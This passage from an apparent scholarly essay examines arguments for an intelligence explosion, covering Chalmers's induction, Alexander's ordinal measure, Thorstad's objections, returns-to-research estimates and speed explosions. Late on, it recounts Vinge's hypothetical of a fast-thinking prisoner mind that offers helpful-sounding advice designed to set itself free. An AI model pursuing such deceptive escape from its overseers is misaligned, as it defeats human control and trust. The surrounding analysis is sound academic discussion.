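Selmer Bringsjord's argument is about what a machine can compute given unlimited time, whereas complexity theory studies how long a computation takes. Some problems can't be solved by any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program, whether it will ever stop. A hypothetical machine that could solve it would belong to a more powerful "super-Turing" class. Bringsjord argues that ordinary machines can never create a machine in this class.

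Chalmers denies that AI++ would have to be super-Turing, and he also doubts that the mathematics fully rules out an ordinary machine creating a super-Turing one. It rules this out only for a machine limited to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains super-Turing processes, an ordinary machine could follow computable steps to build a device that exploits them.

Bringsjord also argued that AI can never reach even the human level, because humans are super-Turing and AI isn't. If he were right, the equivalence premise would be false and the extension premise would have nothing to apply to. He has elsewhere defended the claim about humans with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. People who argue this way hold that humans can recognise truths that a given machine can't prove. Chalmers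 thinks such arguments fail. Even if they succeeded, his answer to Penrose would apply, since engineers could use whatever natural process the brain relies on.

The argument has become harder to defend since 2012. If people had mathematical insight that no ordinary computer could match, we would expect to see it in mathematics, but AI models running on ordinary chips have now proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not.

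### Alexander's ordinal measure

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) presents an argument that would rule out even one step up in intelligence. The paper measures intelligence with ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω × 2, ω^2 and larger ordinals.

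Computer programs can name many of these ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal greater than all of them. So a program that prints a name for 0 is a name for 1, and a program that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is a name for ω. Getting much further requires spotting the pattern in all the earlier steps and jumping beyond it. Alexander conjectures that each such jump takes more intelligence than the last.

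His theorem is about idealised machines that know only truths, draw every simple logical consequence of what they know, and have all eternity to list it. A machine's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it can name, where it must also know that the name is a genuine one. Suppose that machine A knows the code of machine B, and knows that B asserts only truths. Then A must have a higher level than B:

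1. A uses B's code to write a program, P, that prints every program B knows to be the name of an ordinal.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything P prints really is such a name.
3. A therefore knows that P is also the name of an ordinal, the smallest one greater than all of B's. That ordinal is B's level.
4. A's level is greater than every ordinal A can name, so it is greater than B's.

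Alexander then applies this to machines that design other machines. The designer would presumably know its creation's code and want it to believe only mathematical truths. If the designer knows it has succeeded, it must rank above its creation. Even readers who reject ordinals as a measure of intelligence have to accept the weaker result that there can't be an endless chain of machines in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, because ordinals can't descend forever.

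He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable, and he offers a way around the theorem. Two machines could each write part of a third and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the third could rank above both. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever.

Designers can escape the theorem more easily than that, because they seldom know that what they build is truthful. The developers of a language model have all its weights, so they know its code in the sense that matters here, but they can't know that everything it asserts is true, because some of it is false. A designer that had strong evidence, but not certainty, that its creation was reliable would also escape the theorem.

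A deeper fault is that the measure ignores time. Imagine a machine that searches for proofs and outputs only statements that the checking program Lean has verified. Its designer knows its code and, if he also knows that Lean is sound, knows that its outputs are true. An idealised version of the designer, with unlimited time to work through the program by hand, would therefore rank above the machine, even if the machine found in an afternoon a proof that the real designer would never have found. Gwern imagines an ant that comes to understand human civilisation given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, and remarks that the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. Chalmers's argument is about what real systems can do. AlphaGo's engineers would have lost to it at Go, even though they could in principle have calculated every one of its moves with pencil and paper.

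## From one improvement to a long series of them

An extendible method can satisfy the extension premise even if it can't be improved beyond a level just above the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is far above that level, and the amplification premise has to explain how machines get there. From AI+ onwards, each machine designs its successor, so how easily people can improve a method matters less than how much better each machine is at designing than the machine that made it.

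### The induction from AI₁ to AIₙ

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction, a proof that establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. After that, AIₙ₊₁ is any machine that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument runs:

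1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Line 1 is true by definition, and line 3 is only the claim that enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence. Line 2 needs an argument. AI₀ made AI₁, so AI₁ is no more intelligent than the best machine AI₀ can make. Suppose that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can always make something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator can make. Then the best machine AI₁ can make is at least δ above the best AI₀ can make, and therefore at least δ above AI₁. That machine is AI₂, and the same reasoning leads to AI₃ and beyond.

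Good's original reasoning allowed the gains to shrink towards zero. The fixed step δ rules this out by assuming the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and thinks denying it may be an opponent's best hope.

The argument works even if the thesis holds only for machines of a certain type, provided that people can build an AI+ of that type and each machine of the type can build a better one. The thesis also doesn't have to hold forever. If a hundred steps of size δ are enough to reach superintelligence, it can fail at the hundred-and-first. These restrictions protect the argument from the objection that physics must eventually set a limit, though a hundred proportionate gains in a row is still a lot to assume.

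### Steady and shrinking gains

Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundredfold gain in intelligence and that each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1^n times its starting level, which is about 97 times after 48 generations and 107 times after 49. At six months each, 49 generations would take about 25 years, which fits within the "decades" that Chalmers allows.

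He also describes a case of diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain is then:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

Suppose the first machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human creators, and each later generation improves on the last by half the previous percentage. The total gain over humans is 18 per cent after three generations and never exceeds about 21 per cent. Every machine is more intelligent than its creator, as Good's argument requires, but the series never comes close to superintelligence.

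Gains can also shrink without intelligence reaching a ceiling. If the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains are a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence grows without limit, but a hundredfold gain takes about 6 × 10^19 generations, which in practice amounts to a ceiling. Showing that returns diminish is therefore not enough to refute the amplification premise, nor is showing that growth never stops enough to establish it, because the outcome depends on how fast returns diminish.

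### Why the scale matters

These percentages mean something only if intelligence has a scale on which ratios make sense. IQ is not such a scale. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 by convention, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as intelligent as the average person.

Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, four generations of machines might score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, a steady gain of 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines would score 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The gains would then be 2.07, 2.03 and 1.99 per cent, so returns would be diminishing, and a hundredfold rise from 100 on the first scale would be only a doubling on the second.

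His remedy is to allow only measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitive judgements, to treat δ as a ratio, and to define AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence that clearly deserves the name. The argument is then valid but hard to test, because nobody has such a measure. It may be safer to ask whether the series ever reaches a machine that can do some definite thing, such as a century's worth of physics in a year, because the answer doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

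### Capacities G and H

Chalmers also works out in detail the version of the argument that replaces intelligence with specific abilities. It uses a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that we care about for its own sake, such as some kind of reasoning. For any system x, G′(x) is the highest level of G that x can give to a system it creates. G is "self-amplifying", starting from humans, if two conditions hold:

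- People can create a system with more G than they have.
- Among the systems that follow, if one has more G than another, its G′ is greater by at least the same ratio.

Suppose people create AI₁ with δ times their own level of G. By the second condition, the best system AI₁ can create has at least δ times as much G as the best system people can create. Since people created AI₁, the best system they can create has at least as much G as AI₁. The best system AI₁ can create therefore has at least δ times as much G as AI₁. The series continues, and with δ equal to 1.1 it again takes 49 generations to raise G a hundredfold.

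The link between G and H can be much looser, as long as any level of H comes with some sufficiently high level of G. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, the rise in H takes 73 generations instead of 49. H need not rise in the machines that do the designing. For example, Chalmers doubts that better designers would be happier, but thinks they might well be better at creating happy systems.

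This version avoids the objection that intelligent systems may be poor designers, because G can be design ability. But the link to H raises a similar difficulty. An explosion in programming ability might do little to improve scientific judgement, and machines might never reach a "sufficiently high" level of G. The argument also still depends on the proportionality thesis, which is the second condition on G.

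### Turing and the average human

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10 per cent increase in the relevant capacities to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. His one example is Alan Turing. He says the gap in design ability between Turing and an average human was fairly small, but it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average human would have designed nothing of importance.

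Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the example shows the returns at only one point, in the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can agree that returns were high in Turing's time and still expect them to fall over a long series of improvements.

He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. Replacing intelligence with design ability throughout, as the version with G allows, doesn't help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that his own design ability was far above average, not slightly above it.

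Both objections succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support from history. They don't show that it is false. Thorstad thinks they don't have to, because a claim this extraordinary needs correspondingly strong evidence. He points to a famous model of 1960 that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and arrived at an infinite number of people by 2026. (There are a little over eight billion.)

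However, he argues against a stronger claim than the amplification premise. He takes the singularity hypothesis to require accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and objects that even doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain. Twenty years is well within the time Chalmers allows.

### Harder ideas and linear gains

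Thorstad also gives positive reasons to expect returns to fall, mainly that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

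One cause of the decline is the amount there is to learn, and artificial researchers might cope with that better than people. But Thorstad replies that the depletion of easy discoveries is a feature of the problem, so it will affect any researcher. He accepts that it may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and this concession leaves the extension premise largely intact. But even a modest decline becomes a problem when it compounds over many generations.

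He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Energy, factories and the size of atoms set further limits.

His remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in performance. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

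Whether growth is linear depends on the scale, which is a problem for this objection. Chess and Go players measure strength by Elo rating, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad anticipates complaints about his measures and invites defenders to produce a measure that shows consistent exponential gains. METR's time horizons, which came out the following year, are a fair candidate, since the length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially. But developers' use of compute also grew exponentially over that period, so the horizons don't show what would happen if compute use stopped growing. They also measure task length, which isn't the same as intelligence.

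The objection that ideas become harder to find is more serious but incomplete, because an explosion is still possible if the ability to do research grows faster than the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, researchers kept transistor counts doubling every two years between 1971 and 2014, about 21 doublings in all, although the productivity of their research fell by a factor of eighteen. They must therefore have increased their effort about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings of transistor counts. If the chips had been doing the research, the growth in transistor counts would easily have made up for the growing difficulty, at least until the chips reached physical limits.

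### Returns to research

Economists make this comparison with a number called r, the returns to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied it to AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. In this setting, r is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software has doubled in quality when the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking.

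The argument begins with a toy model in which one AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting faster.

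The general rule follows from the definition of r. If software quality S grows with cumulative research effort E, then in suitable units:

S = E^r

To double S, researchers must multiply E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Meanwhile, each doubling of S makes the AI researchers twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the results are:

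| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for seven doublings (a 128-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 127 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.6 months |

When r is 1.2, all the doublings fit into about nine months, after which the formula gives an infinite result. Real software would reach a limit before then, and r would fall to zero as it reached that limit. When r is 0.7, the doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and keep getting longer.

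Forethought calls this second outcome a "fizzle", but growth slows without ever ending, unlike in the series that stops at 21 per cent. Even with r at 0.5, software would become 128 times better in under eleven years. The amplification premise allows decades, so if r stayed constant, it might not need r to exceed 1.

The larger difficulty is that doubling software quality is not the same as doubling intelligence. A 128-fold gain might mean only that the same chips can run 128 times as many copies of the same system. Chalmers's conclusion does not follow from r unless AI researchers can turn the extra thinking into much more capable machines.

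### Estimating r

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to predict whether the feedback loop will explode, although it can be misleading if each researcher added in parallel contributes less than the last.

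Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, for which Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). For other kinds of software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles like 3-SAT. A rough calculation for algorithms in general, based on efficiency gains of 28 per cent a year and workforce growth of about 7 per cent, gives about 4.

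Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate by up to a factor of two for gains that come after the main training, such as better prompting and tools, and by perhaps another factor of two because efficiency figures miss new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, and in the scenario the supply is fixed.

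The adjustments are about as large as the disagreement they are meant to settle, and they are mostly informed guesses. The final estimates range from each doubling taking twice as long as the last to each taking about 70 per cent as long. On these estimates, diminishing returns need not prevent an explosion, since all of them already include diminishing returns and some still have doublings getting faster.

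But Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too. Historical estimates of r hold only for the range in which they were made, and nobody has measured r for machines beyond the human level. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall, but sees no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of the first machines that can do AI research. It argues that humans were simply the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and that developers will probably train those machines with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which should leave plenty of room to make training more efficient.

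Training time is a separate constraint. If every new generation needs months of training, an explosion can't happen in days, however high r is. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could allow both a run a third as long and a system ten times larger. Shorter runs may not be necessary for Chalmers's purposes, since forty-nine generations at two months each would take about eight years.

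### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Artificial researchers need compute both to think of ideas and to test them. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a growing number of them may end up waiting for the results of the same few experiments. How much this would slow them depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, firms respond to a 1 per cent rise in the price of labour relative to compute by using 2 per cent more compute per worker. Each input can replace the other fairly well when the elasticity is above 1, but the scarcer input limits output when it is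 below 1.

They ran the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers:

- In the baseline version, research depends on the total amount of research compute. The elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily.
- In the "frontier experiments" version, research depends on how many experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

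An explosion is plausible with the baseline figure. With the other figure, an explosion could happen only if new ideas made further ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of human researchers could set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, and decades of human research support their view.

The data are not good enough to show which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close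 fit is not much evidence in its favour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent, almost the reverse of what Whitfill and Wu assumed.

We therefore have to rely on arguments about how research works. Forethought points out that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, so researchers might one day train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Artificial researchers with time to spare could choose experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before starting, and stop each run as soon as the result was clear.

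Whitfill and Wu respond that although better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a GPT-3-sized experiment, they also make the largest models more powerful, so the number of experiments that researchers can run at the frontier stays the same. The disagreement therefore depends on how far small experiments can replace large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much past progress came from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. If that is unavoidable, better algorithms will help less when the supply of chips stops growing. But the pattern may only reflect what researchers were looking for, since they had little reason to study algorithms for small machines while their machines kept growing.

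### New estimates in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to model the research process in detail. They ask how much one more point on Epoch AI's capability index raises the productivity of AI research. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
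- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index;
- the number of points gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The gain in research effort must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated that its models made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain works out at about 9 per cent per point, so by this calculation AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

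The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. A fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and a twofold gain would be only 4 or 5 per cent per point. But they also list an estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the returns to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the latest figure is probably higher.

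In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether a single r is enough. Standard models treat research effort as one quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, which is how much work AI gets from a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because the tasks that still need people would hold up the rest if only efficiency improved, and the same fixed stock of compute would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improved.

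The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and its rate of improvement was by far the largest source of uncertainty.

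The capability figure may be too generous because it relies on the growth of METR's time horizons, which may overstate progress on real work. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training, so it can't settle the dispute about bottlenecks. Tadepalli also lists estimates of r for software that are newer than those in the Forethought report. Their central values are 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

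All of these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, which makes an explosion harder to achieve than it would be in practice. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models AI's contribution to other kinds of research, and the further research that the resulting economic growth pays for. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. These feedback loops need factories and investment, so they are slower than a loop through software alone, but they can still be fast enough for an argument that allows decades.

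An acceleration in AI research might also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, which is close to Chalmers's distinction between G and H. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. These capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag, perhaps because AI learns quickly on tasks with checkable results but lacks good data for other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow system might still discover something that makes broad progress possible, such as a way for models to keep learning from a few examples while in use.

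## Making a single system faster

Suppose that a new technique lets the same chips do twice as much thinking. An AI company can use the gain to run one system twice as fast, to run two copies of it, or to run a larger and more capable one. These options roughly match three forms of superintelligence that Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises them:

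- A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on tasks that divide into separate parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals can't. It needn't be faster than a person.

Speed superintelligence doesn't count as AI++, because Chalmers stipulates that speed alone is not intelligence. But Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. A fast enough machine with human-level ability might therefore design AI+, even if it never became AI+ itself.

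Bostrom expects digital minds to be much faster than human minds, since their components would be about ten million times faster than neurons. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites his suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers credits the argument for a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. The model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out is about cheaper machines, though, not faster ones. He supposed that machines had matched human computer scientists and that people kept buying more of them. Two equations describe what happens next:

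dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The variable c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys; both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the community stays the same size. Cheaper computing makes the community grow faster in the first equation, and a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster in the second.

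The two effects reinforce each other, and c reaches infinity in about four and a half years if R is 1, which means spending enough in a year to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at starting prices. It takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and a little over 21 if R is 0.01. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, but he thought hundredfold growth in 11 years was very likely.

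Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a version that depends only on speed in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years, with human researchers doing the work. Suppose that AI researchers of human ability take over and run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so they fit two years of work into one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total time is:

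2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^n) years have passed. The tenth doubling finishes about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and the twentieth finishes two minutes before it. By then the machines are a million times as fast as at the start, and they have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

The speed explosion doesn't need any gain in intelligence, but Chalmers points out that gains in speed and intelligence would work well together. If each two years of work also produced a machine 10 per cent more intelligent, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would fit into the same four years.

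### What the four-year series assumes

The series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each took twice as much as the one before, the machines' extra speed would only offset the extra thinking, and each doubling would still take two years. The difficulty of improving chips has not risen nearly that fast. In Thorstad's example, each doubling of transistor counts took about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before. If speed followed the same pattern, the series would still finish in about 4.7 years.

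The assumption that all of the work speeds up is much harder to defend. Suppose that three months of each two-year cycle go to manufacturing and testing, which faster thinking can't shorten. The first ten doublings would take six years, and the next ten another two and a half. Speed would eventually double roughly every three months, which is still extraordinary, but it would never become infinite.

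Yudkowsky's readers on a futurist mailing list objected at once. In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power "does not equal smartness" and asked for a more detailed argument that it would double every two subjective years. In the same thread, Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years. He pointed out that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory, was hardly rising.

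Two years later, in *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) described the passage as an illustration of positive feedback rather than as a technical argument. He accepted that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time. He also thought the scenario left out too much, including increases in intelligence.

Leitl was early, but he identified a real problem. The rapid rise in ordinary processors' clock speeds ended in about 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers have since focused on putting more processors side by side, so computing power has kept growing mainly for work that can be done in parallel.

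Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a language model can generate text. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip usually has to read all the weights in use from memory. If the weights take up 70 billion bytes and the chip reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Engineers can raise this limit by spreading the weights over many chips that read in parallel, but the chips then lose time exchanging results.

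Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics both prevent computing speed from doubling forever, and that a finite supply of energy would prevent it even in a classical universe. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. That is more than a hundred doublings beyond present chips, but a computer near the limit would be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so engineers will have to stop well short of it. Chalmers concludes only that speed might go far beyond the human level in a relatively short time. The argument for superintelligence needs no more than this, and manufacturing delays of months don't undermine it.

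### The fast-thinking dog

Hanson's other objection, that computer power isn't smartness, would still apply even if the speed explosion happened as described. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind on faster hardware "weak superhumanity" and said strong superhumanity would take more than a higher clock speed. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

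Walsh used the example to argue against the singularity. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone won't make machines more intelligent. He accepted that faster computers had helped AI learn more quickly and from more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubted that a higher clock speed could replace them.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gave several replies. Most IQ tests are timed, so a faster mind would score higher. People have trained animals to use some sign language and do basic arithmetic, so a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess. Some people with most of their brain missing have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are more general than they seem. An Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech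 but could do it if it ran faster.

The processor example supports Walsh more than Yampolskiy. The old processor could transcribe a recording of the same speech if it ran all night, so extra speed lets a processor meet a deadline without giving it a new ability. The IQ test point likewise shows only that the tests partly measure speed. The training argument is better, but thousands of years of training would change the dog's brain, so it would no longer be the same mind running faster. Yampolskiy is right, though, that nobody has run the experiment, which would need an accurate emulation of a dog.

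Everitt and colleagues suggest that the possibility of brain emulation undermines Walsh's argument. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that an emulated person could already play chess and do science before being sped up. The dog example shows that speed can't supply an ability a mind completely lacks. This counts against a fast human-level machine only if the machine lacks some ability that AI+ would have.

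Vinge thought that even weak superhumanity would be formidable. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors. He argued that the prisoner, given years of his own time, could surely come up with helpful-sounding advice that would incidentally set him free.

The philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland have raised a more basic doubt about whether faster hardware would mean faster thought at all. Their magazine article *AI's New Promise* (2012) argues that nobody knows whether brain activity is computation of the ordinary kind, which is one possible reason for the doubt. Brain activity might instead be a "spongy swamp of chemical interactions" that mostly can't be described as computation. If thinking isn't computation, a computer could double its rate of operations without anything thinking twice as fast.

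This worry is reasonable for emulations but has little force against language models, which work by computation whether or not brains do. A model running on hardware that produces tokens twice as fast gives the same answer in half the time, and Chalmers judges intelligence by outputs.

### Speeding up the agent or its surroundings

Whether speed improves decisions also depends on what else speeds up. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that receives information from its environment and acts on it:

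| What speeds up | Effect on the agent's decisions |
|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | No change, unless there is an outside clock |
| Environment only | More information for each decision, but less time to think about it |
| Agent only | More thinking about each observation, but less new information |

If engineers sped up a whole virtual world along with its inhabitants, the inhabitants wouldn't notice unless they could see the real world, which would appear to slow down. People outside would see the inhabitants speed up until their actions were impossible to follow, but the inhabitants need not have become any more intelligent.

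Speeding up only the agent is the relevant case for an AI researcher in the ordinary world. Hutter expects this to improve the agent's decisions, because it can reflect more on what it has seen. He suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, though he finds this less clear than the limit on how much information a slow agent can use.

The gain also depends on the agent's algorithm. Some programs only finish sooner on a faster computer. Others, called anytime algorithms, produce better answers the longer they run. Chess programs, for example, play better when they have time to look further ahead. In experiments with the program Belle around 1980, Ken Thompson found that looking one move further ahead, counting each side's move separately, typically added about 200 rating points, even though Belle's rules for judging a position hadn't changed.

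In simple, well-defined settings such as search and planning, some algorithms reach the best possible decision if they have unlimited computation. On realistic problems, which usually involve learning, Hutter says that their performance levels off below the best possible. His own theoretical agent, AIXI, would make optimal decisions in any situation, but only with infinite computation. Some tasks also have a limit on how well they can be done. Noughts and crosses, for example, has a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and more speed can't improve on it.

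Speed and intelligence are hard to separate in an anytime algorithm. A chess program with three minutes per move can search further on faster hardware and so choose better moves. By Chalmers's behavioural standard, the faster machine is more intelligent at chess. His stipulation therefore works only for systems that do exactly the same thing in less time.

### Speed, memory and a threshold of understanding

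Speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't turn the dog into a person, but there may be no higher kind of mind that differs from ours as ours differs from a dog's. J. Storrs Hall and David Deutsch both hold roughly this view. They think that minds above some threshold of general understanding differ fundamentally only in speed and memory.

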